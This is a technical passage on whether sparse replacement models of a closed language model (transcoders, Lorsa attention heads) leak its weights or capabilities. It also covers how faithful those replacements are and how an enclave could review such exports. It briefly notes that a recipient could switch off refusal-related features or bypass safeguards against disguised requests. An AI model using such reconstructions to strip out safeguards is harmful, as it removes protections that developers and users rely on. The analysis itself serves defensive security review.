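| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate sets of query-key weights | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads active on a token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters in original attention | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters in Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

Lorsa's small heads share query-key weights in groups of 64 or 128. He et al. couldn't simplify the query-key part much further, because accuracy fell sharply if the queries and keys had fewer dimensions than in the original, or if Lorsa had fewer sets of query-key weights than the original had heads. They conclude that a group of Lorsa heads is almost the same as one original head, except that only some of the group's output directions are active at a time.

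In one comparison, Lorsa's reconstruction error was about 11%, similar to that of the best published CLT, although the two numbers describe different layers and models. The error was 11.3% when training started from random query-key weights, 11.2% when it started from the model's original ones, and 12.4% when the original ones were kept fixed. So a team can train a good Lorsa without copying the model's query-key weights into it, and an enclave could forbid copying them with almost no loss of accuracy.

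The method in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) does copy from the original model, setting Lorsa's initial value and output weights from those of the original heads. Training then changes them, but reviewers would need to check how much of the original remains. Lorsa heads can still resemble the original heads when they are initialised randomly. He et al. found that about half of the Lorsa heads in Pythia-160M draw at least 90% of their output from a single original head.

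Researchers have begun to combine Lorsa with transcoders. He et al. replaced both the attention and MLP layers of a two-layer language model and recovered its induction circuit, but the model was too weak to show much else. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) trains both kinds of replacement for a chess model. Every module explains more than 60% of the variance, with Lorsa doing worse in the middle layers. The unexplained variance may approach 40% in some layers, which is large, and a chess model is a poor guide to how a language model would behave.

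Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B in which both the MLPs and attention have sparse replacements. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University built the graphs and calls this combination a "complete replacement model". For each attention component, the graphs show which pairs of features made it read from one position to another. This would fill in the missing step in the Aunt Sally graph. Neither Neuronpedia nor He et al. report how often a complete replacement model matches the original when it runs without error terms.

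That number would matter more for export than any reconstruction error. With transcoders, Lorsa, the embeddings and the normalisation parameters, a recipient could run new prompts, and the single-token limit would no longer apply. The combined model would probably be worse than the replacement models tested so far, because errors in the attention replacement would add to errors in the transcoders. But the developer would have released a complete approximate model, and could no longer rely on a missing part to stop recipients from running it.

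A Lorsa set for Gemma 2 2B at the same eightfold expansion would have roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters. A security team might see it as just another set of interpretability files of about the usual size, so it is again important to review new exports together with earlier ones.

### Do the MLPs hold the knowledge?

A developer might object that this doesn't make transcoders safe to release. The MLPs hold most of the model's parameters and, according to a common view, most of its facts. On this view, attention mainly moves information between token positions, and a recipient with a good copy of the MLPs has the expensive part.

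*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence for this view. The researchers garbled the name of a fact's subject so that the model stopped giving the right answer, then restored its internal activations one part at a time. Restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, was especially effective at recovering the answer. They could also make the model state a different fact by changing the weights of one MLP.

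But this doesn't show that the fact is stored in that MLP. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the layers where such tracing locates a fact are a poor guide to which layers are best to edit. An MLP can be a convenient place to change an answer even if the model stores the fact across many layers.

Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays. Features active at "Jordan" lead to features for basketball, while "plays" and "sport" lead to features that promote sports in general. Suppressing either group makes "basketball" much less likely. Since the transcoder features stand in for MLP computation, this supports the view that MLPs contribute knowledge.

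Attention contributes in two ways. "Jordan" alone could be a country or a river, and a feature in one of the first layers can detect the full name only because attention has already brought "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". Some of the "Michael Jordan" features also raise the probability of "basketball" directly, by a path that goes through attention's output-value weights and no later MLP. The graph doesn't show whether the MLP had already written something about basketball into the residual stream or the output-value weights turn "Michael Jordan" into "basketball". More generally, Lindsey and colleagues caution that graphs for single prompts can't directly show how models store facts.

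In arithmetic, attention seems to select useful properties of numbers as well as move them between positions. For "36+62=", He and colleagues found six Lorsa heads in Llama 3.1 8B that carry information to the last position, three for each number. One of the heads for 36 responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 meets all three conditions.

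A recipient might try to read facts from the transcoders without running any text. With the embedding table, they could calculate which tokens most directly activate a feature. Dunefsky and colleagues did this for a GPT-2 small feature and got fragments such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggest a feature for Polish and other European surnames. The method works for features that respond to single tokens, but it would have trouble with a name like "Michael Jordan", which spans more than one token.

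The recipient could also look at the fixed connections between features. Many of these are misleading, because two features can have a strong connection even if they are never active on the same text. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many seemed to have nothing to do with games. The list became much clearer when they weighted each connection by how often and how strongly the features were active together, which requires running the model on a lot of text. Exporting these statistics with the transcoders would make stored knowledge considerably easier to find.

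In narrow domains, the weights can be interpreted with less additional information. Ameisen and colleagues kept only the connections between features active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems, and most of those connections made sense. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promoted answers ending in 5. A recipient could learn that the model has memorised parts of an addition table, but the model would still need attention to bring both numbers to the same position before it could add them.

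The objection is partly right, because transcoders probably carry a good deal of a model's knowledge. A developer worried about one dangerous subject should search the features for it before approving an export. But most facts in a model are also in public text and in models anyone can download, and a recipient can't easily use the rest without attention layers. The value of the MLPs' knowledge to a recipient therefore depends mainly on whether they can get those layers another way, for instance by training new ones around the transcoders.

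## Whether the replacement responds to changes as the original does

A recipient who obtained working attention layers could run the replacement model on any prompt, including prompts unlike the test text. They could also alter the model, for example by switching off features that lead to refusals. Agreement between the replacement and the original on ordinary text is weak evidence about whether they would agree in either case.

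The functions |x| and x² agree at −1, 0 and 1, so someone who tested only those inputs could mistake one for the other. At 3, however, they give 3 and 9. The text used to test a language model contains far more inputs, but it is still a small sample of what people might type.

Changes inside the model can expose differences between the replacement and the original that no prompt would. If two models reach the same answer by different steps, deleting one step may break one model but not the other. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which a replacement reaches its outputs by the same steps as the original. Researchers who ask to export a transcoder set usually want this quality because they hope to learn how the closed model works.

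### Making the same change in both models

Ameisen and colleagues tested faithfulness by making the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, then comparing the effects. The two models start from identical activations because the error terms, which stay constant throughout, make up the difference. The researchers froze the attention patterns in both models and made each change at a single token position.

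The researchers tried three kinds of change: adding a random vector to the residual stream, adding a feature's encoder vector, and altering an earlier feature. They consider the last the most realistic. A random vector may point in a direction the model hardly uses, and encoder vectors are the directions the replacement is most sensitive to.

At each later layer, they subtracted the activations of the unaltered run from those of the altered run. If the result is $\delta$ for the original and $\hat\delta$ for the replacement, the two measures are

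$$\text{cosine similarity} = \frac{\delta\cdot\hat\delta}{\lVert\delta\rVert\,\lVert\hat\delta\rVert}, \qquad \text{normalised error} = \frac{\lVert\hat\delta-\delta\rVert^2}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}$$

Cosine similarity compares only the directions of the two effects, while the error also depends on their sizes. If the original changes by (1, 0) and the replacement by (0.8, 0.6), the cosine similarity is 0.8 and the error is 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.4.

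Those are about the values that Ameisen and colleagues report one layer after the change. Their appendix gives a wider range of 0.6–0.8 for the cosine similarity of the largest CLT on the 18-layer model. Two unrelated directions in a residual stream of thousands of numbers would have a cosine similarity near zero, and a replacement that didn't respond at all would have an error of 1. So the CLT captures much of the immediate effect, though even at a cosine similarity of 0.8, the effects in the replacement and the original model point 37 degrees apart.

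The gap between the replacement's response and the original's grew with each further layer. The direction of the effect drifted gradually, but its size could be far off. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators cause this. If a change doubles the length of the residual stream, the original model divides by a number twice as large, which dampens the effect, but the local replacement model still divides by the old number.

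A recipient's replacement model would compute its own denominators, so it might avoid this problem. But it would also lack the error terms and the frozen attention patterns, which keep the two models close in the test. These results therefore don't show how closely a recipient's model would follow the original after a change.

Larger CLTs were slightly worse at matching the direction of the original's response and clearly worse at matching its size, even though they match the original's next token more often. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a larger CLT with better agreement on ordinary text is also more faithful. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities to CLTs and lower error one layer after the change, but in the largest sets their error grew slightly faster over the following layers.

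### Why some of the 0.72 correlation is built in

In a second test, Ameisen and colleagues checked whether attribution graphs predict the results of removing a feature's effect from the original model. On 20 prompts, they removed the effect of every feature in the graph and recorded how much the activations of later features changed. For each feature, they altered the MLP outputs at its layer and the next two, then ran the rest of the model with its attention patterns frozen.

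They compared these changes with the influence between each pair of features in the graph, summed over all the paths between them. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, was 0.72. A value of 1 would mean that the rankings matched exactly, and 0 would mean that they had no overall tendency to agree.

Part of this agreement follows from how the test works. Suppose feature A has an activation of 1 and a decoder vector of (2, 0), and feature B has an encoder vector of (1, 0). The graph predicts that removing A will lower B's input by 2. The experiment subtracts the same decoder vector and measures the result with the same encoder vector, so B's input does fall by 2, provided nothing in between responds to the change. Ameisen and colleagues describe such direct effects as "nearly forced" to agree.

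Knock-on effects are a stronger test of the replacement than direct effects. If the graph shows feature A exciting B and B exciting C, removing A lowers B almost automatically, but C responds as predicted only if the original model's MLPs pass the change on. The correlation of 0.72 covers direct and knock-on effects together, so the correlation for knock-on effects alone would probably be lower. The figure also doesn't account for sign, because the graph's influence scores have none, so a feature that the graph shows exciting another could in fact suppress it and still count towards the agreement.

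Predictions were also roughly right in individual experiments. To change an answer, the researchers often had to set a feature to a negative multiple of its normal activation, because setting it to zero had too little effect. They suspect that their features capture only part of the mechanism.

In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku was adding 36 and 59. When the researchers inverted the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, as if the last digits were 9 and 9. By the same logic, inverting the features for the final 9 should give 92, but Haiku answered 91. The features affect the last digit, but the graph doesn't reliably predict which digit will replace it.

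An exported set would therefore be more useful to outside researchers for suggesting experiments on the closed model than as a substitute for those experiments. The researchers would need someone inside the enclave to run them.

### A transcoder that memorises what the model computes

In real language models, nobody knows the full circuit, so researchers can't check a transcoder's steps directly. In a toy model, they can set the true circuit themselves. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, used a layer that computes the absolute value of each entry in its input:

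$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

One neuron handles an entry's positive values and another handles its negative values. In the training data, each entry is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learned almost exactly the same neurons as the layer.

Olah then made one input much more common than the rest. This was the point $p$, with 1 in its first three entries and 0 elsewhere, and it made up 5% of the data. The transcoder learned a new feature specifically for that point:

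$$\text{contribution to } y = p\cdot\text{ReLU}(w\,(p\cdot x) - b)$$

The original layer has nothing like this feature. It handles $p$ by the same rule as every other input.

Training favours the new feature because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Under the general rule, three features are active at $p$, one for each nonzero entry. The memorised feature produces the whole output by itself, so two fewer features are active whenever $p$ appears. In Olah's transcoder, the ordinary features for those three entries also shifted so they stayed off at $p$.

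The mistake doesn't show at $p$, but it does at nearby inputs. Suppose $w = 1$, $b = 2$, and the ordinary features also stay off near $p$. At (1, 1, 1), the memorised feature's activation is 3 − 2 = 1, and the output is correct. If the first entry falls to 0.9, the activation also falls to 0.9, and the transcoder outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) instead of the correct (0.9, 1, 1). A small change to one entry has altered all three outputs, and a perturbation test can find this kind of difference.

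Olah found that these memorising features form when the training data repeats a point and the loss rewards sparsity, and that the product of the two factors determines whether they appear. Both are present when researchers train transcoders on web text, which repeats licences, legal notices and famous quotations many times. The language model may have memorised these passages too, in which case a feature for one of them would be faithful. Someone with only the transcoder can't tell whether the model memorised a passage or only the transcoder did. That would be a problem for an outside auditor who wanted to know, for example, whether a closed model had memorised a copyrighted text.

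Olah calls the note very preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in its claims. The note does show that the problem can occur in a very simple setting, and that training the transcoder to match the layer's derivatives as well as its outputs largely fixed it there.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) also tests transcoders on a model whose true features are known. The transcoder's reconstruction error was 1%, but the vectors it wrote had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, an angle of about 45 degrees. A sparse autoencoder did worse on both measures, with an error of 3.8% and a similarity of 0.465. Predicting a layer's output from its input therefore seems to help recover the layer's true features, but even a reconstruction error near zero doesn't guarantee that they have been recovered.

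### How a CLT can skip a step

Olah points out that a per-layer transcoder can't use a method very different from the original model's, because it has to reproduce the result of every step. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to match each other's memory after every operation would probably be the same program.

A CLT has more freedom because features that read an early layer can produce the output of a much later one. It is like a sorting program that has to show the right list after every step but can compute each list from the original instead of from the previous one.

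Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper listed for the machine-learning conference ICML, showed that CLTs can take advantage of this freedom. They built a two-layer model by hand to compute a logical formula:

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

XOR is true when its two inputs differ. Each input is 1 or −1, so there are 16 possible inputs. The first layer has two neurons for each XOR, and the second layer has a single neuron that combines them:

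$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$

$$g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), both XORs are true. Neurons $e$ and $g$ are 1, $f$ and $h$ are 0, and $i$ is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only one XOR is true, $i$ is 1 − 1 = 0.

The per-layer transcoders learned both steps. The CLT also reproduced every output perfectly, but its second-layer features were never active. Its eight working features were all in the first layer and formed a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the formula is true, and wrote the XOR results and the final answer together, so in the CLT the final answer doesn't depend on the XOR results.

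The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because an extra decoder vector adds much less to the penalty than an extra feature does. The tanh in the penalty is almost flat for a clearly active feature. If the feature's penalty is 0.995λ, a second decoder vector of the same length raises it only to 0.9996λ, while a separate feature at the later layer would add another 0.995λ. The penalty therefore favors early features that write the results of later steps, whether or not the original model works that way.

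Commenters on an online version of the work questioned how much this matters. One wanted to see inputs on which the CLT and the original give different outputs, and said unfaithfulness was a concern only if it caused wrong predictions on unusual inputs. Another argued that a single layer could compute the whole formula, so it might not matter that the CLT used only one.

Lange replied that a one-layer CLT can't be faithful here because the real circuit has two steps, and that people use CLTs to learn how the model solves a task. He agreed that a faithful replacement should also behave like the original on new data. But he considers faithfulness a stronger requirement than matching behavior, since two programs could multiply every pair of numbers correctly by different methods.

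A simplified version of the lookup table supports both sides. In this version, one feature detects (1, −1, 1, −1) by computing ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) and writes the result directly to $i$, and three similar features detect the other true cases.

| Test | Original model's $i$ | Lookup table's $i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Input (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| Same input, with $e$ deleted before the second layer | 0 | 1 |
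| Input (1, 1, 1.5, −1.5) | 1 | 0 |

The last row is the kind of case the first commenter asked for. The original's answer there is logically wrong, since the first two inputs are equal, but an exact copy would make the same mistake. Lange's point also holds, because this lookup table gives exactly the same $i$ as the original for all inputs between −1 and 1, including fractions. Deleting $e$ therefore reveals a difference that testing inputs in that range cannot.

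A developer worried about leaked capability has more reason to adopt the commenter's standard, because capability depends on outputs. A scientist who wants to know what the closed model is doing needs Lange's standard.

### Signs of the same problem in language models

Evidence from real models is less direct. Lange and colleagues trained CLTs and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had roughly even activity across layers. In attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the direct contributions to the answer came from the first two layers with a CLT, but they came about equally from every layer with per-layer transcoders. The Gemma comparison used transcoders from different developers, so other training differences may explain part of the result.

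The two kinds of transcoder also led to conflicting explanations of how Gemma completes the MIT software licence with the word "sell". The per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts, and suppressing them changed the model's prediction to "selling". The researchers found no equivalent features in the CLT's graph, where the completion looked like pure memorisation. They acknowledge that the CLT's graph could be right and the per-layer graph could include steps that Gemma doesn't perform, since nobody knows the true circuit.

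Newer results suggest CLTs don't move everything into the earliest layers. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. Their method allows 360 active features per token, and training determines how they are divided among the layers. Layer 3 received 13.8 on average, more than its low reconstruction error would suggest, which the researchers consider consistent with the argument of Lange and colleagues. But layer 16, in the part of the model that is hardest to reconstruct, received the most, at 14.4. A JumpReLU CLT on the same model also had the most active features at layer 16.

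The last layer had only 0.9 active features per token, and features from earlier layers produced part of its output. This could mean the CLT skips real steps late in the model, or that the last layers mostly repeat what earlier ones computed. Counts of active features can't distinguish these explanations.

The norm of the residual stream often grows from layer to layer, so a model has to keep strengthening a piece of information for later layers to use it. This produces near-duplicate features, which a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) merges.

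An example from Ameisen and colleagues shows how this merging could go wrong. They gave their 18-layer model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose correct completion is Denmark. The per-layer graph contained a path with seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the CLT merged into features at layer 1. But in the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features kept strengthening each other. The CLT's graph doesn't show this mutual strengthening.

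If the original model has the same loop, suppressing Denmark halfway through should weaken the later Copenhagen signal. In the CLT, the signal wouldn't weaken, because features at layer 1 have already set its strength. Ameisen and colleagues call the CLT unfaithful here only to the extent that the original contains the loop, which they haven't established.

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, compares a CLT with a circuit that other researchers had already partly worked out. Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features on GPT-2 small. It had 79 active features per token and a token accuracy of 59%, which Goodfire considers consistent with the results of Ameisen and colleagues. Goodfire used the war-dates task on which Dunefsky and colleagues had tested a transcoder, and set the starting year to 1711.

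In an earlier study, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found MLP neurons that raise the probability of years after the starting year and lower the probability of years before it. Goodfire found features with a similar purpose, but their individual roles differed. One of the most influential features promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it could favour 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another affected the prediction only when the starting year was 11. A third promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

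The features with very narrow ranges look more like entries in a lookup table than the original neurons do. But Goodfire chose its features using a single prompt with 11 as the starting year, so it was likely to find some that respond to 11. It also measured each feature's effect in isolation, and several features together may produce a more general rule. The replication is good evidence that CLTs find relevant features without much manual work, but weaker evidence that CLTs use a different method from the original model.

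### Faithfulness and accuracy can come apart

The lookup table for the logical formula is correct on all 16 normal inputs, even though it skips a step. An unfaithful replacement can still usefully copy a model's behaviour on familiar text. A developer shouldn't treat evidence of unfaithfulness as protection against a leak, because a recipient who wants routine code or translations doesn't need the original's internal steps.

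A replacement can also follow the right steps but give inaccurate answers. Suppose a copy of the Boolean model keeps both steps but writes each XOR result at three-quarters strength. For (1, −1, 1, −1), its answer is 0.75 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.5 instead of 1. If someone deletes $e$, its answer falls to 0, as the original's does. On the unusual input (1, 1, 1.5, −1.5), it again gives 0.5 where the original gives 1. A scientist could use this copy to learn how the original works, but it would be a poor substitute for anyone who needed correct answers.

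The worst set of transcoders to export would be one that reproduces the original's outputs accurately but doesn't respond to changes as the original does. It would give away much of the model's ordinary behaviour while misleading the researchers who asked for the transcoders. It might also lose some of the original's safeguards against disguised requests, such as the scrambled request for a password-stealing macro.

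Replacing only some layers is another way to look for internal differences. If a replacement represents information differently from the original, the original's remaining layers may process its outputs incorrectly. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) applies this test to sparse adapters that imitate the effect of reasoning training on a 7-billion-parameter model. When the researchers omitted one part of the training loss, the error in the model's internal activations stayed low, but KL divergence rose substantially when they mixed adapter layers with the target model's layers.

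Reviewers would have to run this test and the perturbation tests inside the enclave, because both require the original model. They could then publish the results with the transcoders, including how many layers pass before the original and the replacement respond differently. Recipients can't measure this themselves, and without these results they can't tell which of their findings apply to the closed model and which apply only to its replacement.

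## How closely transcoder weights match the original MLP weights

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 open transcoders for models of 1 to 27 billion parameters and found that many features are close copies of single neurons in the original MLPs. This happens even though training a transcoder doesn't require the MLP's weights, and different weights can produce nearly the same outputs.

A developer might accept that a recipient can roughly imitate the MLPs but still object to handing over the MLPs' actual weights. Individual neurons can also matter a great deal. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control a model's subject-verb agreement. In the replacement tests described earlier, pruned neurons with a fitted correction matched the original model's probabilities more closely than transcoders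 did.

### The two directions of a gated neuron

A transcoder feature reads its input with one encoder vector. A neuron in a gated MLP reads it with two, a row of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and a row of $W_{\text{up}}$:

$$g = w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x, \qquad u = w_{\text{up}}\cdot x, \qquad a = \sigma(g)\,u$$

For large positive $g$, functions such as GELU return almost $g$, so the neuron's activation $a$ is roughly $g\,u$. For example, a neuron with gate vector (1, 0) and up vector (0, 1) has an activation of about 9 for the input (3, 3) and about −9 for (3, −3). Its activation for (3, 0) is zero because $u$ is zero.

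This neuron is therefore strongly active in two directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), the sum and difference of its gate and up vectors. Shabalin and Piotrowski call these the neuron's effective encoders. When they sampled 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B, strong activations roughly followed these two directions.

Each neuron multiplies its column of $W_{\text{down}}$ by its activation, so a negative activation writes the opposite vector. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count every neuron twice, once for each sign, so the 10,240 neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 4B have 20,480 pairs of reading and writing directions.

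A *neuron feature* is a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder both match those of the same neuron with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. Most of the transcoders have a tight cluster of features that score high on both sides, and these thresholds roughly separate it from the rest. Matches this close can't be due to chance, because two random directions in a 2,560-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, and even the best of 20,480 random comparisons would usually stay below 0.1.

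### How common the copies are

The table shows the lower-L0 Gemma transcoders two-thirds of the way through each model, with a threshold of 0.6. Each transcoder has 262,000 features.

| Model | Neurons in the layer | Neuron features | Share of dictionary | Share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 15,000 | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10,240 | 23,000 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15,360 | 41,000 | 15.6% | 73.7% |
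| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 97,000 | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Neuron features are a minority of each dictionary, but they account for most feature activations because they are active, on average, more than ten times as often as other features.

Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute neuron features' rising share of the dictionary to the number of neurons, which grows with the model while the transcoder's width stays the same. That seems to be only part of the reason, because from 1B to 27B the number of neurons triples but the number of neuron features grows more than sixfold. The 27B transcoder has over twice as many neuron features as the layer has neuron directions, so some neurons must have several near-copies. Four models from one family are too few to establish whether the trend continues, but a developer of a much larger model has no reason to assume it reverses.

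In the other suites, features that copy MLP neurons are fewer relative to how often they activate. In the Qwen 3 transcoders, these features make up 4.5–11.8% of the dictionary but about half of all activations. In two transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B, they account for 59% and 65% of activations.

For a developer, the more important number is the share of the MLP's neurons that have a copy among the transcoder's features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained TopK transcoders of several widths on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. At a threshold of 0.7, 78% of the neurons had a matching feature in the transcoder with 32,000 features, and 93% did in those with 256,000 and a million. At a threshold of 0.9, the share rose from 56% with 32,000 features to 86% with a million.

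These percentages come from comparing only the decoders with $W_{\text{down}}$, so they overstate how many neurons a transcoder copies completely. The transcoder with 256,000 features had 14,200 that matched a neuron on both sides. Even if each copied a different direction, they would cover only 69% of the layer's 20,480 neuron directions.

An earlier comparison of decoders at layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B found far fewer matches (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*). Only 5.7% of neurons had a transcoder feature with a cosine similarity above 0.9, and 41% had none above 0.3. Of the transcoder's features, 66% had no neuron above 0.3.

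Several differences could explain the gap. Their transcoder had 16,384 features for 9,216 neurons, fewer than two per neuron, and it covered a layer only halfway through the model. Their search also looked for the largest positive cosine, so it would miss a feature that copies a neuron's negative side. Gemma models rescale each MLP's output, and the cosines depend on whether a researcher corrects for this. I expect these differences explain much of the gap, but nobody has run both methods on the same transcoder. The result is a reason not to assume that the 93% applies to every layer or every set.

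Neuron features can also reproduce what the neurons do. Other researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons at layer 18, and switching these off lowered accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. In one transcoder for that layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features that write to the same part of the residual stream as those neurons. Removing these features' contributions from the model lowered accuracy to 30.6%. Sixty-three of the 87 had decoders that closely matched the addition neurons, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect.

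### Derivatives, training seeds and starting points

Shabalin and Piotrowski used three more tests to find out whether the remaining features also correspond to something in the MLP.

One compares derivatives. A layer's Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes for a small change in each input number. A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum over its active features, each of which contributes its decoder vector times its encoder vector. In the earlier example of one token's pass, feature A had encoder (1, 0) and decoder (1, 0), and feature B had encoder (0, 1) and decoder (2, 4), so

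$$J = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}2\\4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\0 & 4\end{pmatrix}$$

Raising the second input by 0.1 raises the two outputs by 0.2 and 0.4.

At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The features that resemble neurons reached about 0.3 on their own, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. Neuron-like features are bound to score well because the MLP's Jacobian is itself a sum over neurons. The other features' low score is more informative, since features that accurately combined several neurons should have scored well too.

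Even 0.3 is low. A transcoder with 50 active features responds to at most 50 independent directions of change, far fewer than a dense MLP. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues point out this limit in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* and report derivative comparisons on Anthropic's 18-layer research model. The match seemed to get worse as the transcoders grew, so a larger dictionary may contain more copies of neurons but respond less like the MLP.

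Another test retrains the transcoder with a different random seed, which changes only the starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of the features in a sparse autoencoder with 131,000 features recurred across seeds. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted a transcoder feature as recurring if the other run had a feature whose encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the original's.

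| Width of TopK transcoder | Recurring features | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

About nine in ten neuron features recur at every width in the table. Widening the transcoder from 32,000 features to a million adds only about 12,000 recurring ones, so most of the extra features depend on the seed.

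The result depends on the type of transcoder. In JumpReLU transcoders with 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred, but only 13,000 of those were neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain the other 54,000, which must reflect something reproducible in the MLP or its inputs. So the features that aren't neuron features are not all noise.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that sparse autoencoder features that don't recur across training runs have little effect individually, but as a group reflect low-dimensional structure that reappears in every run. For example, two runs might describe the same plane with different pairs of vectors. If transcoders behave the same way, comparing features one by one understates how much two runs have in common.

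The last test measures how far each encoder has moved from its random starting direction. In a TopK transcoder, the median neuron feature was nearly at a right angle to its start. For other features, the median cosine with the start was 0.48, so about 23% of the encoder's squared length still comes from the random start and contains no information about the model. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most features that were still active had moved a long way, whether or not they matched a neuron.

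### Starting the training from the model's own neurons

Researchers usually start a transcoder from random weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried *neuron initialisation*, which sets each encoder to one of the MLP's effective encoders plus 10% random noise, and each decoder to zero. Training then proceeds as usual.

Most encoders stay near where they started. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with 256,000 features, the share of encoders with a cosine similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% with random initialisation to 92%. For decoders, which started from zero, the share rose from 12% to 93%. Under the stricter definition, which requires both a feature's encoder and decoder to closely match the same neuron, 69% of the features in a comparable transcoder still didn't count as neuron features.

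A team could have good reasons to use neuron initialisation, since it reaches the same loss faster and leaves fewer dead features. But the exported file then contains copies of the original weights that training has altered, whereas with random initialisation any resemblance to those weights comes from learning to imitate the MLP's outputs.

Averaging the features that started from the same neuron might undo some of the alteration. A transcoder with 262,144 features has about 13 for each of the layer's 20,480 neuron directions. Before training, averaging the 13 noisy copies would shrink the noise by a factor of about 3.6 (the square root of 13). Training moves the copies apart, and it is unknown how well their average would still match the neuron. A recipient would also need to work out which features started from the same neuron.

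An enclave could require random initialisation, though this would slow training and leave more dead features. It shouldn't rely on the team's word, because a transcoder initialised from neurons and barely trained would be close to a direct export of the gate and up weights, but its file would look like any other transcoder file. Reviewers with access to the model can check by measuring how many encoders resemble a neuron. The share is 92% with initialisation from neurons and 11% with random initialisation.

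### What a closed model's transcoders might reveal

All 13 transcoders imitate open models, so we can only infer that these results apply to a closed model. If a closed model's MLPs are similar, a set of per-layer transcoders would contain the approximate directions of many of the MLPs' real neurons, even if the team never read the model's weights.

Anthropic's researchers found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that track how far along a line of text the model is. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for similar features at layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, and seven of the eight clearest each followed the activity of a single neuron. Haiku's features may copy neurons too, but only someone with Haiku's weights could check.

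How much would a recipient learn about one neuron from one feature? Let $n$ be the neuron's direction and $f$ the feature's, both of length 1. If their cosine is 0.7, then

$$n = 0.7\,f + 0.714\,r, \qquad 0.7^2 + 0.714^2 \approx 0.49 + 0.51 = 1$$

The recipient doesn't know the vector $r$, which is perpendicular to $f$. So the feature leaves 51% of the neuron's squared length undetermined, and in Gemma 3 4B that part could point in any direction within the other 2,559 dimensions. At a cosine of 0.9, the undetermined part falls to 19%. For most neurons at layer 22, the decoders of wide transcoders reach a cosine of at least 0.9.

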